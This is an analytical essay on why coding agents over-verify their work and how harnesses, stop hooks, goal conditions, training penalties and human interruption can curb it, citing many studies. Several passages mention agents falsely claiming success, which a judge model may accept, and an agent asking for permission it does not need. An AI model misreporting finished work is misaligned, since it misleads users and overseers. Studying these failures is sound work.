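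Liu's method has a smaller advantage over the controller than it appears from the counts of 0 and 40. Neither continued past finished work, so judging by the counts, Liu's method properly completed 31 of the 66 unfinished runs and the controller completed 26. In the other 35, Liu's method blocked a false claim of success, which helps a user who would otherwise have believed it, but the agent still hadn't finished when the run ended.

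Compared with the controller, the method added 0.9 turns, about 4,700 tokens and a quarter of a cent per run. Writing the list of requirements for each kind of task is probably a larger burden. The tasks were also synthetic, and Liu designed the faults to match the things the program checks. A certificate proves only that the answer follows from the record. If the list leaves out a requirement, or the tool returned a false figure, the program will pass a wrong answer.

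### When a check needs repeating

A passing test is evidence about the code as it was when the test ran. Gao and colleagues propose storing each result with hashes of the code and the tests. A hash is a short string computed from files that changes if any of the files change. If both hashes still match, the result stands and the agent has no reason to rerun the test. If either has changed, the agent must get a new result.

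Researchers tested what happens when an agent acts on an old result. In one task, a program that shifts letters along the alphabet had the wrong shift, 12, which a repair changed to 4. The researchers then gave Qwen2.5-7B the failure report from before the repair, as if it described the current program. In all five trials, the model changed the shift back to 12.

The larger experiment started from correct programs for 27 tasks, with five trials each, and allowed the model to leave the program unchanged. Qwen2.5-14B broke 34 of the 135 correct programs when given an old failure report, 4 when given a current report, and 17 when given neutral text of the same length. So part of the harm from the old report came from asking the model to reconsider finished work.

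Qwen2.5-14B fixed 120 of 135 wrong programs when it had a current report. Under Wu and colleagues' rule for repairs, that rate makes another revision worthwhile until the agent is about 97% sure that the program is right. If the harness keeps supplying the last failure report after the fault is gone, the agent should stop when it is about 78% sure.

A guard built on these ideas had mixed results. It matched evidence to the code, accepted only patches that passed a further set of tests, and kept the last good version. In a new trial with the 7B model, ordinary agents broke 13 of 135 correct programs and guarded agents broke none, though all 13 came from three tasks. Guarded agents also repaired fewer wrong programs, 93 compared with 100. The guard showed no reliable effect on 24 bugs from real projects, mainly because nearly all runs ran out of allowed actions before finishing anything.

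The matching rule is still a good guide to when a repeated test is redundant, provided the hash covers everything the test depends on. For a web page, that can include the database and browser, because a change to either can break the page even when its own code stays the same.

### Detecting repetition

A harness can apply this rule without the agent's cooperation. It records each command with its result and a hash of the project at the time. When the agent repeats a command on an unchanged project, the harness returns the stored result with a note that nothing has changed. If the agent keeps repeating commands, the harness can block tool calls and prompt the agent for a final report. The harness should allow two or three repeats of tests that fail partly by chance, and it should ignore small differences between screenshots, since a blinking cursor is enough to make two images differ.

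Afoud and Wu (2026) propose a similar design in *VReAct*. Their controller would keep an index of rejected attempts and stop an agent that failed the same check twice for the same reason. They haven't built the index, but they tested a simpler version with fixed checks on each step and a limit on rejections. On questions that needed four linked searches, agents running a small model without these checks answered none of ten, and every run ended at a step or token limit. Agents with the checks but no separate planning stage answered eight of ten and declined the other two.

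The pilot had only 47 runs. The checked agents also had loop controls, including one that determines whether the harness executes a repeated action. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of these controls from that of the checks, so it's unclear how much repetition detection contributed.

Much of the redundant checking on Weinberger and Hozez's tasks seemed to consist of rereading files and repeating reasoning, which exact matching would miss.

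### Stop hooks and goal conditions

Claude Code lets a developer add a completion test as a stop hook, which runs whenever the agent finishes responding. The hook can be a script that runs the tests and, if they fail, blocks the agent from stopping and gives it the reason, so the agent continues. Anthropic also offers two kinds of hook in which a second model decides whether the agent can stop. In one, the model makes a single judgement from the information the hook receives. The other, still experimental, starts a helper agent that can open files and run commands.

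Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes the /goal command, which takes a condition in ordinary words, such as "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean". After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible to meet. If it isn't yet met, the agent starts another turn, using the model's reason as guidance. Otherwise, the goal ends.

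The small model can't run commands or open files. It has access only to what the agent has put in the conversation, so it may accept a false report of success. A script that runs the test itself is safer for an unattended run.

Both devices mainly prevent premature stops. They run when the agent has already stopped calling tools, so an agent that takes fifty screenshots before it reports is first evaluated after the fiftieth. To cut the checking short, the developer needs a test that runs during the turn. Claude Code allows this, because a model-judged hook can run after a tool call and, by default, ends the turn if the model does not approve. A developer could write a hook that ends the turn once the required test has passed on the final code, and limit it to test commands so that the model isn't called after every action.

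### "The page must look perfect"

A completion test can cause over-verification if its condition is badly written. Suppose Willison had set the goal "the page must look perfect". The agent removes the scrollbar and reports that the page looks good. The small model has no definition of perfect, so it may accept this at once. It may also reply that the agent hasn't checked other window sizes and, a turn later, that the spacing around a button looks uneven, with each reply becoming the agent's next instruction.

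The scrollbar doesn't change after the first turn, and how long the agent keeps working depends on chance. If the small model has a 5% chance of accepting the page after each turn, the agent will need 20 turns on average, and there is a 36% chance that it will still be working after the twentieth.

Claude Code's built-in safeguards may not end such a run. By default, Claude Code overrides a stop hook that has blocked the agent eight times in a row, but only if the agent made no tool calls in between. Goals have a similar safeguard, which stops the loop after several turns without tool use. An agent that takes another screenshot each time is using a tool, so neither safeguard would apply. In documentation from July 2025, Anthropic already warned that a stop hook should check whether it has caused a continuation before, to keep Claude Code from running indefinitely.

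Anthropic advises that a lasting condition should have one measurable end state, a stated way of proving it, and any constraints on what may change. It also suggests adding a limit on turns or time. For the scrollbar, that might read:

> In Safari, with scrollbars set to always show and the dialog open, the measuring script returns a height of 0 pixels for the horizontal scrollbar in the empty text box. Only the style sheet has changed. The agent stops after 10 turns even if these conditions aren't met.

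The agent can meet this condition with one measurement after its last edit. The condition specifies the browser because the fault appeared only in the real Safari, and it doesn't require the agent to check the rest of the page.

The choice of measurement also determines how much of the problem the agent has to fix. A CSS rule that hides the overflow would satisfy the condition above. If the condition instead required the contents to be no wider than the box, hiding the overflow would normally fail, because browsers include hidden contents in the width they report. The agent would then have to fix the placeholder that made the contents too wide. Willison might not have wanted the extra work, but a developer who wants the cause removed has to ask for that.

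Giving a reviewer an open-ended task causes the same problem as asking for "perfect" work. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some, even in sound work, and that fixing them all leads to unneeded layers of code and to tests for cases that can't happen. It advises having the reviewer flag only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

### Checking only selected steps

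A completion test comes at the end of a run, but a bad decision early on can waste all the work that follows. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) checks decisions before the agent carries them out. This is a different kind of verification, since it compares possible next actions instead of testing finished work, but it raises the same question of when a check is worth the effort.

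The system uses a small model trained to score actions. When the coding agent proposes an action, the small model predicts its effect and how much progress it will bring, then scores it. If the score meets a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, the small model scores them all, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score.

To train the small model, the researchers took 6,000 steps from successful runs by stronger agents, tried several alternative actions at each step and recorded what happened. GPT-5.6 then scored the alternatives, and the small model learned to predict those scores from the action alone.

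The table gives results on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Costs are multiples of the same agent's cost with no checking.

| Agent and method | Steps checked | Issues resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, no checking | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, every step, judging its own actions | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, every step, small untrained judge | 100% | 76.4% | 2.26 |
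| MiniMax-M2.7, selected steps | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no checking | 0% | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, every step, judging its own actions | 100% | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, every step, small untrained judge | 100% | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selected steps | 3.6% | 74.3% | 1.13 |

Checking every step shortened the runs. MiniMax took 39 steps instead of 46 when it judged its own actions. But it had to write and compare three candidate actions at each step, which took far more work than the shorter runs saved.

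More frequent checking can also lower the success rate. On a harder subset of 202 tasks, one version of the trained model resolved 72.3% when it intervened in about one step in 200, but 67.2% when it intervened in every step, slightly less than with no checking. The model can spot a poor action but can't reliably pick the best of three similar ones. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is because it learned from widely differing actions, whereas the candidates in a real run all come from one agent and may barely differ.

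An earlier trial compared simple rules for choosing which steps to check. MiniMax resolved 76.6% of issues at 1.29 times the baseline cost when it compared alternatives only in the final phase of the job, and 75.0% at 1.39 times the baseline cost when it did so at every fifth step. The advantage of checking near the end is tentative, because these were single runs and the gap is eight tasks out of 500.

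The case for checking selected steps is much weaker than the case against checking every step. The main gains, of under two points, are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Zou and colleagues chose MiniMax's threshold using 202 tasks from the benchmark on which they then reported results, although a single untuned threshold for DeepSeek produced a similar gain. Even though they count the small model as free to run, the cost per resolved issue rises by about 7% for MiniMax. Each additional resolved issue costs as much as about five ordinary runs, so selective checking is worthwhile only if a resolved issue is worth considerably more than the agent normally spends on one.

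### Does training cause over-verification?

A better stopping rule in the harness corrects a habit that the model already has. Training may be where the habit comes from.

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task several times, and training makes the choices in its higher-scoring attempts more likely. If a correct result scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a correct run with five tool calls scores the same as one with fifteen. A useless check then doesn't lower the agent's score, and a check with even a tiny chance of catching a fault raises its average score. This is the same as giving effort zero weight in the rule for one more check, so the agent would learn to check whenever there was any chance of a benefit.

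That is a plausible hypothesis, but the evidence for it is indirect. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a judge examine 221 runs by two sizes of Qwen3.5 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. The judge found that 82.8% of runs contained tool calls the agent could have dropped or merged, and it classed 68% of all calls as removable. The most common kind added no new information. This category includes both re-verifying a confirmed result and searching aimlessly. The rate was similar at both sizes, so Ye and colleagues suspect that the training objective is the cause. But two models from one family may share many other causes, and Ye and colleagues also cite work in which models called tools too often even before they were trained as agents.

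*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) studies a setting closer to coding. During training, agents' runs grew longer when the reward came from final tests and shorter when it came from a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the work. The shorter runs weren't the result of agents submitting early. However, the two rewards differ in more than whether they favour using fewer steps, and the extra steps in the longer runs may have been useful.

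A controlled experiment suggests that rewarding only the final answer lets unnecessary searches persist but doesn't necessarily cause them. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on factual questions, which benefit from web search, and maths problems, which don't. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it didn't discourage unnecessary searches. With ordinary training, the agents searched on fewer than 4% of maths problems. When the researchers attached a meaningless label to the factual questions in training, and later to maths problems, the label led one agent to search on 40% of school maths problems.

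None of these experiments tested whether rewarding only success makes a coding agent recheck work that has already passed. A direct test would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, penalize only one of them for each call it makes, and count how often each reruns a passing test.

### Charging for unneeded calls

Penalising unneeded tool calls during training could help even if the hypothesis is wrong. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a second model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one. Unneeded searches on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less. Accuracy on labelled school problems rose from 83.0% to 92.8% for the agent that had searched most. However, a correct run with two unneeded calls scored zero, the same as a wrong answer with none, so a less reliable judge could easily teach an agent to give up too soon.

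*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) reports that a strong penalty early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools altogether. Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional efficiency reward and saw it drift towards making no tool calls. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trained agents to judge code, a constant penalty on length cut the median run from 10 turns to 7 but lowered the success rate from 62.3% to 59.1%.

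Several methods therefore penalize only successful runs. In training, *FrogNano* (2026), a small coding agent, could use a set number of tokens without penalty. Each doubling beyond that number reduced a correct run's reward by the same amount. Long failed attempts received no extra penalty, so the agent could still explore hard problems. *Beyond the Verdict* went further and penalized only the longest of the high-scoring runs, and only on tasks where at least a quarter of the attempts shared the top score. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalized calls beyond the fewest that had produced a good answer to the same question. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allowed some calls beyond the number in a reference solution.

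Ye and colleagues object to targets like *LightSearcher*'s, because the target tightens as the agent's own runs get shorter. They instead fix a budget for each task before training, by having a model reduce a successful run to its essential steps. For a correct run, their reward is

$$R = 1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big), \qquad u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{repeated calls}}{\text{budget}} + \text{share of evidence missing}$$

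Here *u* is the run's usage divided by its budget, and *γ* controls how steeply the reward falls as *u* rises. The tanh function keeps the reward between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose the budget is five calls, *γ* is 1 and the agent finds all the evidence. A correct run with five different calls scores 1, and one with ten different calls scores 0.62. If five of the ten repeat earlier calls, those five count twice and the score drops to 0.52. A failed run can earn partial credit for evidence it found, but always less than any correct run, so the agent never gains by giving up a right answer to save calls.

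The missing-evidence term deals with lucky guesses. An agent that answers correctly without calling any tool scores 1, no better than if it had used the whole budget and found all the evidence, so it gains little by skipping the search.

The agent also learns two settings from one round of training. A "low" tag in the prompt penalizes each call more heavily than a "high" tag does, and the user picks a tag when running the agent. On GAIA, five of the six combinations of model size and tag had a higher success rate and made fewer calls than the untrained model. The sixth matched the untrained model's success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. On one task, the largest model made 15 calls before training and 3 or 7 afterwards, depending on the tag, and answered correctly each time.

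The results were less consistent on four other sets of questions, which required several linked searches each. The largest and smallest models kept or improved their success rates with fewer calls, but the middle one, with 9 billion parameters, lost accuracy at both settings. The experiment also didn't include coding tasks. A coding agent that learns to skip redundant checks might also skip the test after its last edit, so a developer who tries this should count untested submissions as well as unnecessary checks.

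## Human interruption

A person can stop a run that the prompt, the harness and the model's training would all let continue. The user often knows how much the result is worth, which the agent has to guess. But the user must first notice that the run has used a lot of time or compute, and by then may be busy with something else.

### Four ways to step in

The most direct way to end over-verification is to stop the agent. In Claude Code, the user sees the agent's commands and edits as they happen and can interrupt at any time. Interrupting takes a second, but the user has to follow the work closely enough to recognise waste, which can be hard. When Willison looked at his terminal, he saw a script that listed the windows on his screen and had to work out what it was for.

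A user can also send a message while the agent works, to correct it or narrow the task. The model can't take in new text in the middle of a call, so the harness has to hold the message. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set on a simulated phone, uses a harness that queues new events and adds them to the context just before the next model call. The agent therefore finishes its current action before it sees the message, even if that action is a twenty-minute test run. Even a one-sentence message can change the task enough that earlier edits no longer fit.

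Approval takes the most attention. By default, Claude Code shows the user each proposed action and waits for permission. A refused action leaves nothing to undo, although the effects of earlier actions remain. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical session has about four prompts, each of which leads to around ten actions on average. If each approval takes five seconds, approving forty actions takes more than three minutes, or about $5.56 of a $100-an-hour developer's time.

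Most of the attention users give to approval requests doesn't change what the agent does. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the approval rate at 93%, which would mean about 71 seconds of attention for each refusal. Approvals are also a poor defence against over-verification. If an agent takes fifty screenshots, each one is harmless, so the user has no particular reason to refuse the thirtieth.

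Finally, the harness can send an alert when a run passes a threshold, such as $5 or ten minutes, so the user doesn't have to watch until then. The alert should report what the agent has found and what it plans to do next, as well as the amount spent, so that the user can decide how to respond without reading the history. The developer has to choose whether the agent keeps working until somebody replies, which adds to the bill, or pauses, which leaves its unfinished edits in place.

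### What a stopped run leaves behind

If Willison had stopped his agent just after it measured the text box, the measuring server and the local copy of the site would probably still have been running. The scrollbar setting in the test copy of Chrome might still have been changed, because the agent restored it only later. The temporary folder would have held a test page and a file of measurements, and some copy of the site's templates would have contained a script that pressed a key automatically. None of this is serious, but he would have had to find it all after a run he had mostly not watched.

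Version control stores earlier states of a project's files, so it can reverse the agent's edits to them if the user saved a state before the run. It can't shut down a server, restore a browser setting or recall an email. A harness could record each change the agent makes outside the project, along with the command that reverses it.

Most changes an agent makes can be reversed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls from customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. The loss from stopping an agent is therefore usually the time it takes to tidy up.

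A user who isn't worried about harm can send a message telling the agent to undo its temporary changes, report what it has found and finish. At the prices given earlier for Fable 5.1, each call needed for this costs about 2.5 cents for 100,000 tokens of cached context, plus the cost of new output. An immediate stop is better when the agent is damaging something or has ignored a message.

An agent that stops without a report can waste all the work it has done so far. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers and read the 50 with the lowest success ratings. One of the most common failures was that the user interrupted and ended the session before the agent had delivered anything useful.

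### When a question is worth asking

The agent can also ask whether to go on. If *s* is the chance that the user says "stop", *W* is the cost of the remaining work and *a* is the cost of the user's attention, asking pays when

$$s\,W > a$$

Suppose about $10 of work remains, and a reply takes one minute of a developer's time at $100 an hour. That minute costs $1.67, so asking saves money on average if the chance that the developer says "stop" is above about 17%. The table gives this threshold for other cases.

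| Work remaining | Reply takes 1 minute | Reply takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 83% | Never worth asking |
| $5 | 33% | Never worth asking |
| $10 | 17% | 83% |
| $20 | 8% | 42% |
| $40 | 4% | 21% |

A reply can easily take five minutes if the user has to stop other work, remember the task and read a long history. Whether asking is worth the money can therefore depend on how clear the question is.

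The formula assumes that the finished result would be worth nothing to a user who says "stop". If it would be worth $4, stopping saves only $6 of the $10, and the threshold rises from 17% to 28%. The threshold also rises if the cached copy of the context expires before the user replies, because the harness has to store it again. On Fable 5.1, this costs about $1.25 for 100,000 tokens instead of 2.5 cents, which raises the threshold to about 26% when $10 of work remains.

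Asking the user can be useful even if the answer isn't "stop." The user might accept a cheaper result, which would save most of the money and still get the task done. The question is worthless only if the agent would do the same thing whatever the user replied, just as a check is worthless if it can't change the decision.

An agent is unlikely to know *s*, but a developer can estimate it by recording how often users say "stop" at a given level of spending. Each "continue" makes a later "stop" less likely, so the gaps between questions should grow. In a $40 run, asking at $5, $10 and $20 takes three replies, while asking after every $5 takes seven.

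### Where the scrollbar agent could have asked

The best moment to ask a question was after the agent had failed to reproduce the scrollbar in three test browsers and had identified Safari as the default. Before that, it had no reason to expect a long job. Soon afterwards it began building a test page and a way to take screenshots, and each tool it built reduced the money that asking could save.

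Asking only which browser Willison was using would have gained little, because the agent could look up the default itself. It couldn't look up whether he needed the cause or just wanted the scrollbar gone. A good question would have covered that, with the likely cost and the state of his machine:

> The scrollbar doesn't appear in the test versions of Chrome, Firefox or WebKit. Your default browser is Safari. Did you see it there? A one-line rule would probably hide the scrollbar, but we wouldn't know what caused it. To find the cause, I would need to build tools to measure the page in Safari, which may cost about $10 more. Do you want me to hide it or find the cause? So far, the only things to undo are a local copy of the site and a scrollbar setting in the test copy of Chrome.

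The $10 is a guess. If it's about right, the question was worth asking as long as Willison had a better than one-in-six chance of choosing the cheap fix. That seems plausible for a glitch in a project under development, although he had asked for the cause and later watched the work "in fascination". He was also away from his computer for part of the run, so the agent might have waited several minutes for an answer.

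### How often people and agents stop

Anthropic's February study of interactive Claude Code use measnures how often users interrupt a turn, which runs from a user's prompt until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

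Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges two other possible explanations: experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and the product's default settings push beginners towards approvals.

The study also classified why people interrupted. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases, Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". Given the interruption rates, that is roughly 1% of turns. This is the nearest available measure of how often users cut off an agent for doing too much, but it is crude because the category includes frozen programs as well as agents that won't stop checking, a model did the classifying, and wasteful runs that nobody was watching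 aren't counted.

Claude also stops itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. It also stopped to gather test results, clarify a vague request, or ask for a password or other access. The common reasons Anthropic lists don't include the effort of continuing.

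Newer data differs from Anthropic's on whether users or agents stop runs more often. In Baumann and colleagues' collection, which runs to September 2026, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, while Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3%. They call the difference from Anthropic's result surprising but don't explain it. The two groups of users differ, since Baumann and colleagues studied open-source developers who had chosen to publish their session logs. The definitions may also differ, because Anthropic's reasons for stopping include requests for approval and access, which a narrower definition of clarification would exclude. It is therefore unclear whether agents or users stop more runs.

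Users in this newer collection mostly waited for the agent to finish. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after 45.7% of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so they usually had little to gain by interrupting. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted at least 55 minutes, and over-verification could waste much more time in those.

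Anthropic's June study of about 400,000 sessions found that users made about 70% of planning decisions but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the work. Planning decisions, as the study defines them, include what to do, which approach to take, and what counts as done. So users still make many of the decisions about when a task is finished, but they may make them between turns, while an over-verifying agent does its excess checking within a single turn.

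Judging whether a check is needed probably takes some knowledge of the task. In the June study, the agent took about 12 actions per prompt from users the classifier rated as experts, compared with five for novices. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices ended with a failed session and no code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else. Novices may therefore need an alert that explains the choice more fully, even though their runs are shorter.

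### New instructions partway through

A message to a working agent helps only if the agent acts on it. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested six models on 165 tasks on simulated websites. They gave the agent an incomplete or partly wrong request, then sent a second message once it had taken 60% of the actions it used in an uninterrupted run. The second message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition.

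When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% without the message. It took slightly fewer actions on average and generated about 8% more text. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 38% and generated 44% more text. For all six models, most of the gain came within about ten actions of the message. These are 2025 models, and current ones may do better.

In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a new starting point. The agent left the old one in the map's form and reported times for the wrong journey. When a user redirects an agent, the agent may therefore need to recheck work it had already settled. These checks aren't redundant, because the task has changed.

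Withdrawing a condition is the closest of the three to telling an agent that its work is good enough. Agents succeeded on many of these tasks even without the message, which mainly helped them finish sooner. The experiment didn't include a plain instruction to stop or measure whether agents cleaned up after one.

Two newer coding benchmarks also include a simulated user. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) starts each of its 75 tasks with an incomplete request, and the simulated user reviews the agent's plan, inspects its files and reveals the remaining requirements through feedback. *SWE-Together* (2026) rebuilds 109 tasks from real sessions, and its simulated user intervenes when the agent's progress requires it. Stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer interventions, so people may need to supervise agents less as models improve.

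Sometimes the user wants to pause a job rather than change it. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) studies this for agents that navigate a physical space. The agent has to carry out an inserted task, then resume the unfinished one from wherever the inserted task left it. A coding agent faces a similar problem if a user interrupts its debugging to ask for an urgent change to the same files.

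### When developers tell agents to pause

Anthropic's guides for Fable 5 and Opus 5 are both meant to keep questions rare. The instruction for Fable 5 allows the agent to pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide. For Opus 5, Anthropic suggests that the agent decide routine matters itself and ask only if the user's request could mean two substantially different tasks.

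For runs that nobody is watching, the Fable 5 guide suggests telling the agent that the user can't answer, that a question will block the work, and that it should go ahead with any reversible action that follows from the request. This is partly because, late in a long session, Fable 5 occasionally asks for permission it doesn't need. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly says that the company's models should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

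Neither Claude guide lists cost as a reason to pause. The scrollbar run stayed within the request, its changes were reversible, and the agent could find out what it needed from the machine, so under the Fable 5 instruction it had no clear reason to ask as the bill rose to $12. The Opus 5 wording might have prompted a question, because explaining a scrollbar and removing it are different jobs. An agent could also treat how much the user will pay as input that only the user can provide, but the instruction doesn't mention money, so a developer shouldn't rely on that reading.

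A developer could add a condition for this case:

> Also pause if the work is taking much more effort than the request suggests. Report what you have found, how much more effort finishing is likely to take, and what result might be acceptable with the least further effort.

The agent can follow this instruction only if it knows how much it has spent. It is probably safer for the harness to notify the agent once, when spending passes the threshold, than to show it a running count. No published test shows how well agents follow such an instruction.

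### Do questions defeat the purpose?

Someone who delegates a task wants to stop thinking about it. Seven one-minute questions cost $11.67 of a developer's time, nearly as much as the whole scrollbar session, and that excludes the harm from interrupting the developer's other work. An agent that waits for each answer is even worse for a user who has gone out, because they may come back an hour later to find that the agent has asked a question and done no work since.

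Asking more often may not help much. Daniel Vaughan (2026) summarises an experiment with coding agents that could ask a user questions. Kimi K2.6 asked on 87% of tasks, with an average of 8.71 questions each time, and resolved 68.5% of those tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked on 68.8%, with an average of 3.06 questions, and resolved 66.0%. If each answer takes a minute and the user's time is worth $100 an hour, Kimi's questions cost about $14.50 each time it asked and Claude's cost $5.10. The models and sets of tasks differed, and the account is second-hand, so this is only weak evidence that the extra questions were poor value. Vaughan also reports that asking the right questions raised Claude's success rate by 14.6 percentage points over an agent that asked none.

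The objection applies strongly to asking users to approve every step, but much less to asking a single question when a run becomes unusually long. In Baumann and colleagues' data, nine turns in ten last less than a minute and a half, so an alert after ten minutes would affect fewer than one in ten, and probably far fewer. The same data suggests that agents ask too little, since Claude Code asks in about 3% of turns and users object to the result of nearly half. But many of those objections were probably to mistakes that no question would have prevented.

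An agent can keep working after it asks a question. Anthropic suggests giving Fable 5 a tool that displays a message to the user without ending the agent's turn, though the model rarely uses the tool unless the prompt specifies when to. The agent could use it to ask about the scrollbar, then do a small task, such as reading the style rules for the text box, while it waits for a reply.

The developer also has to decide what the agent should do if the user doesn't reply. For a small, reversible job, the agent should usually report its findings and stop, because a user who wants more can say so and loses little except time. For a long job that somebody needs by morning, the agent should continue until it reaches its cap, because waiting for an answer could lose a night's work.
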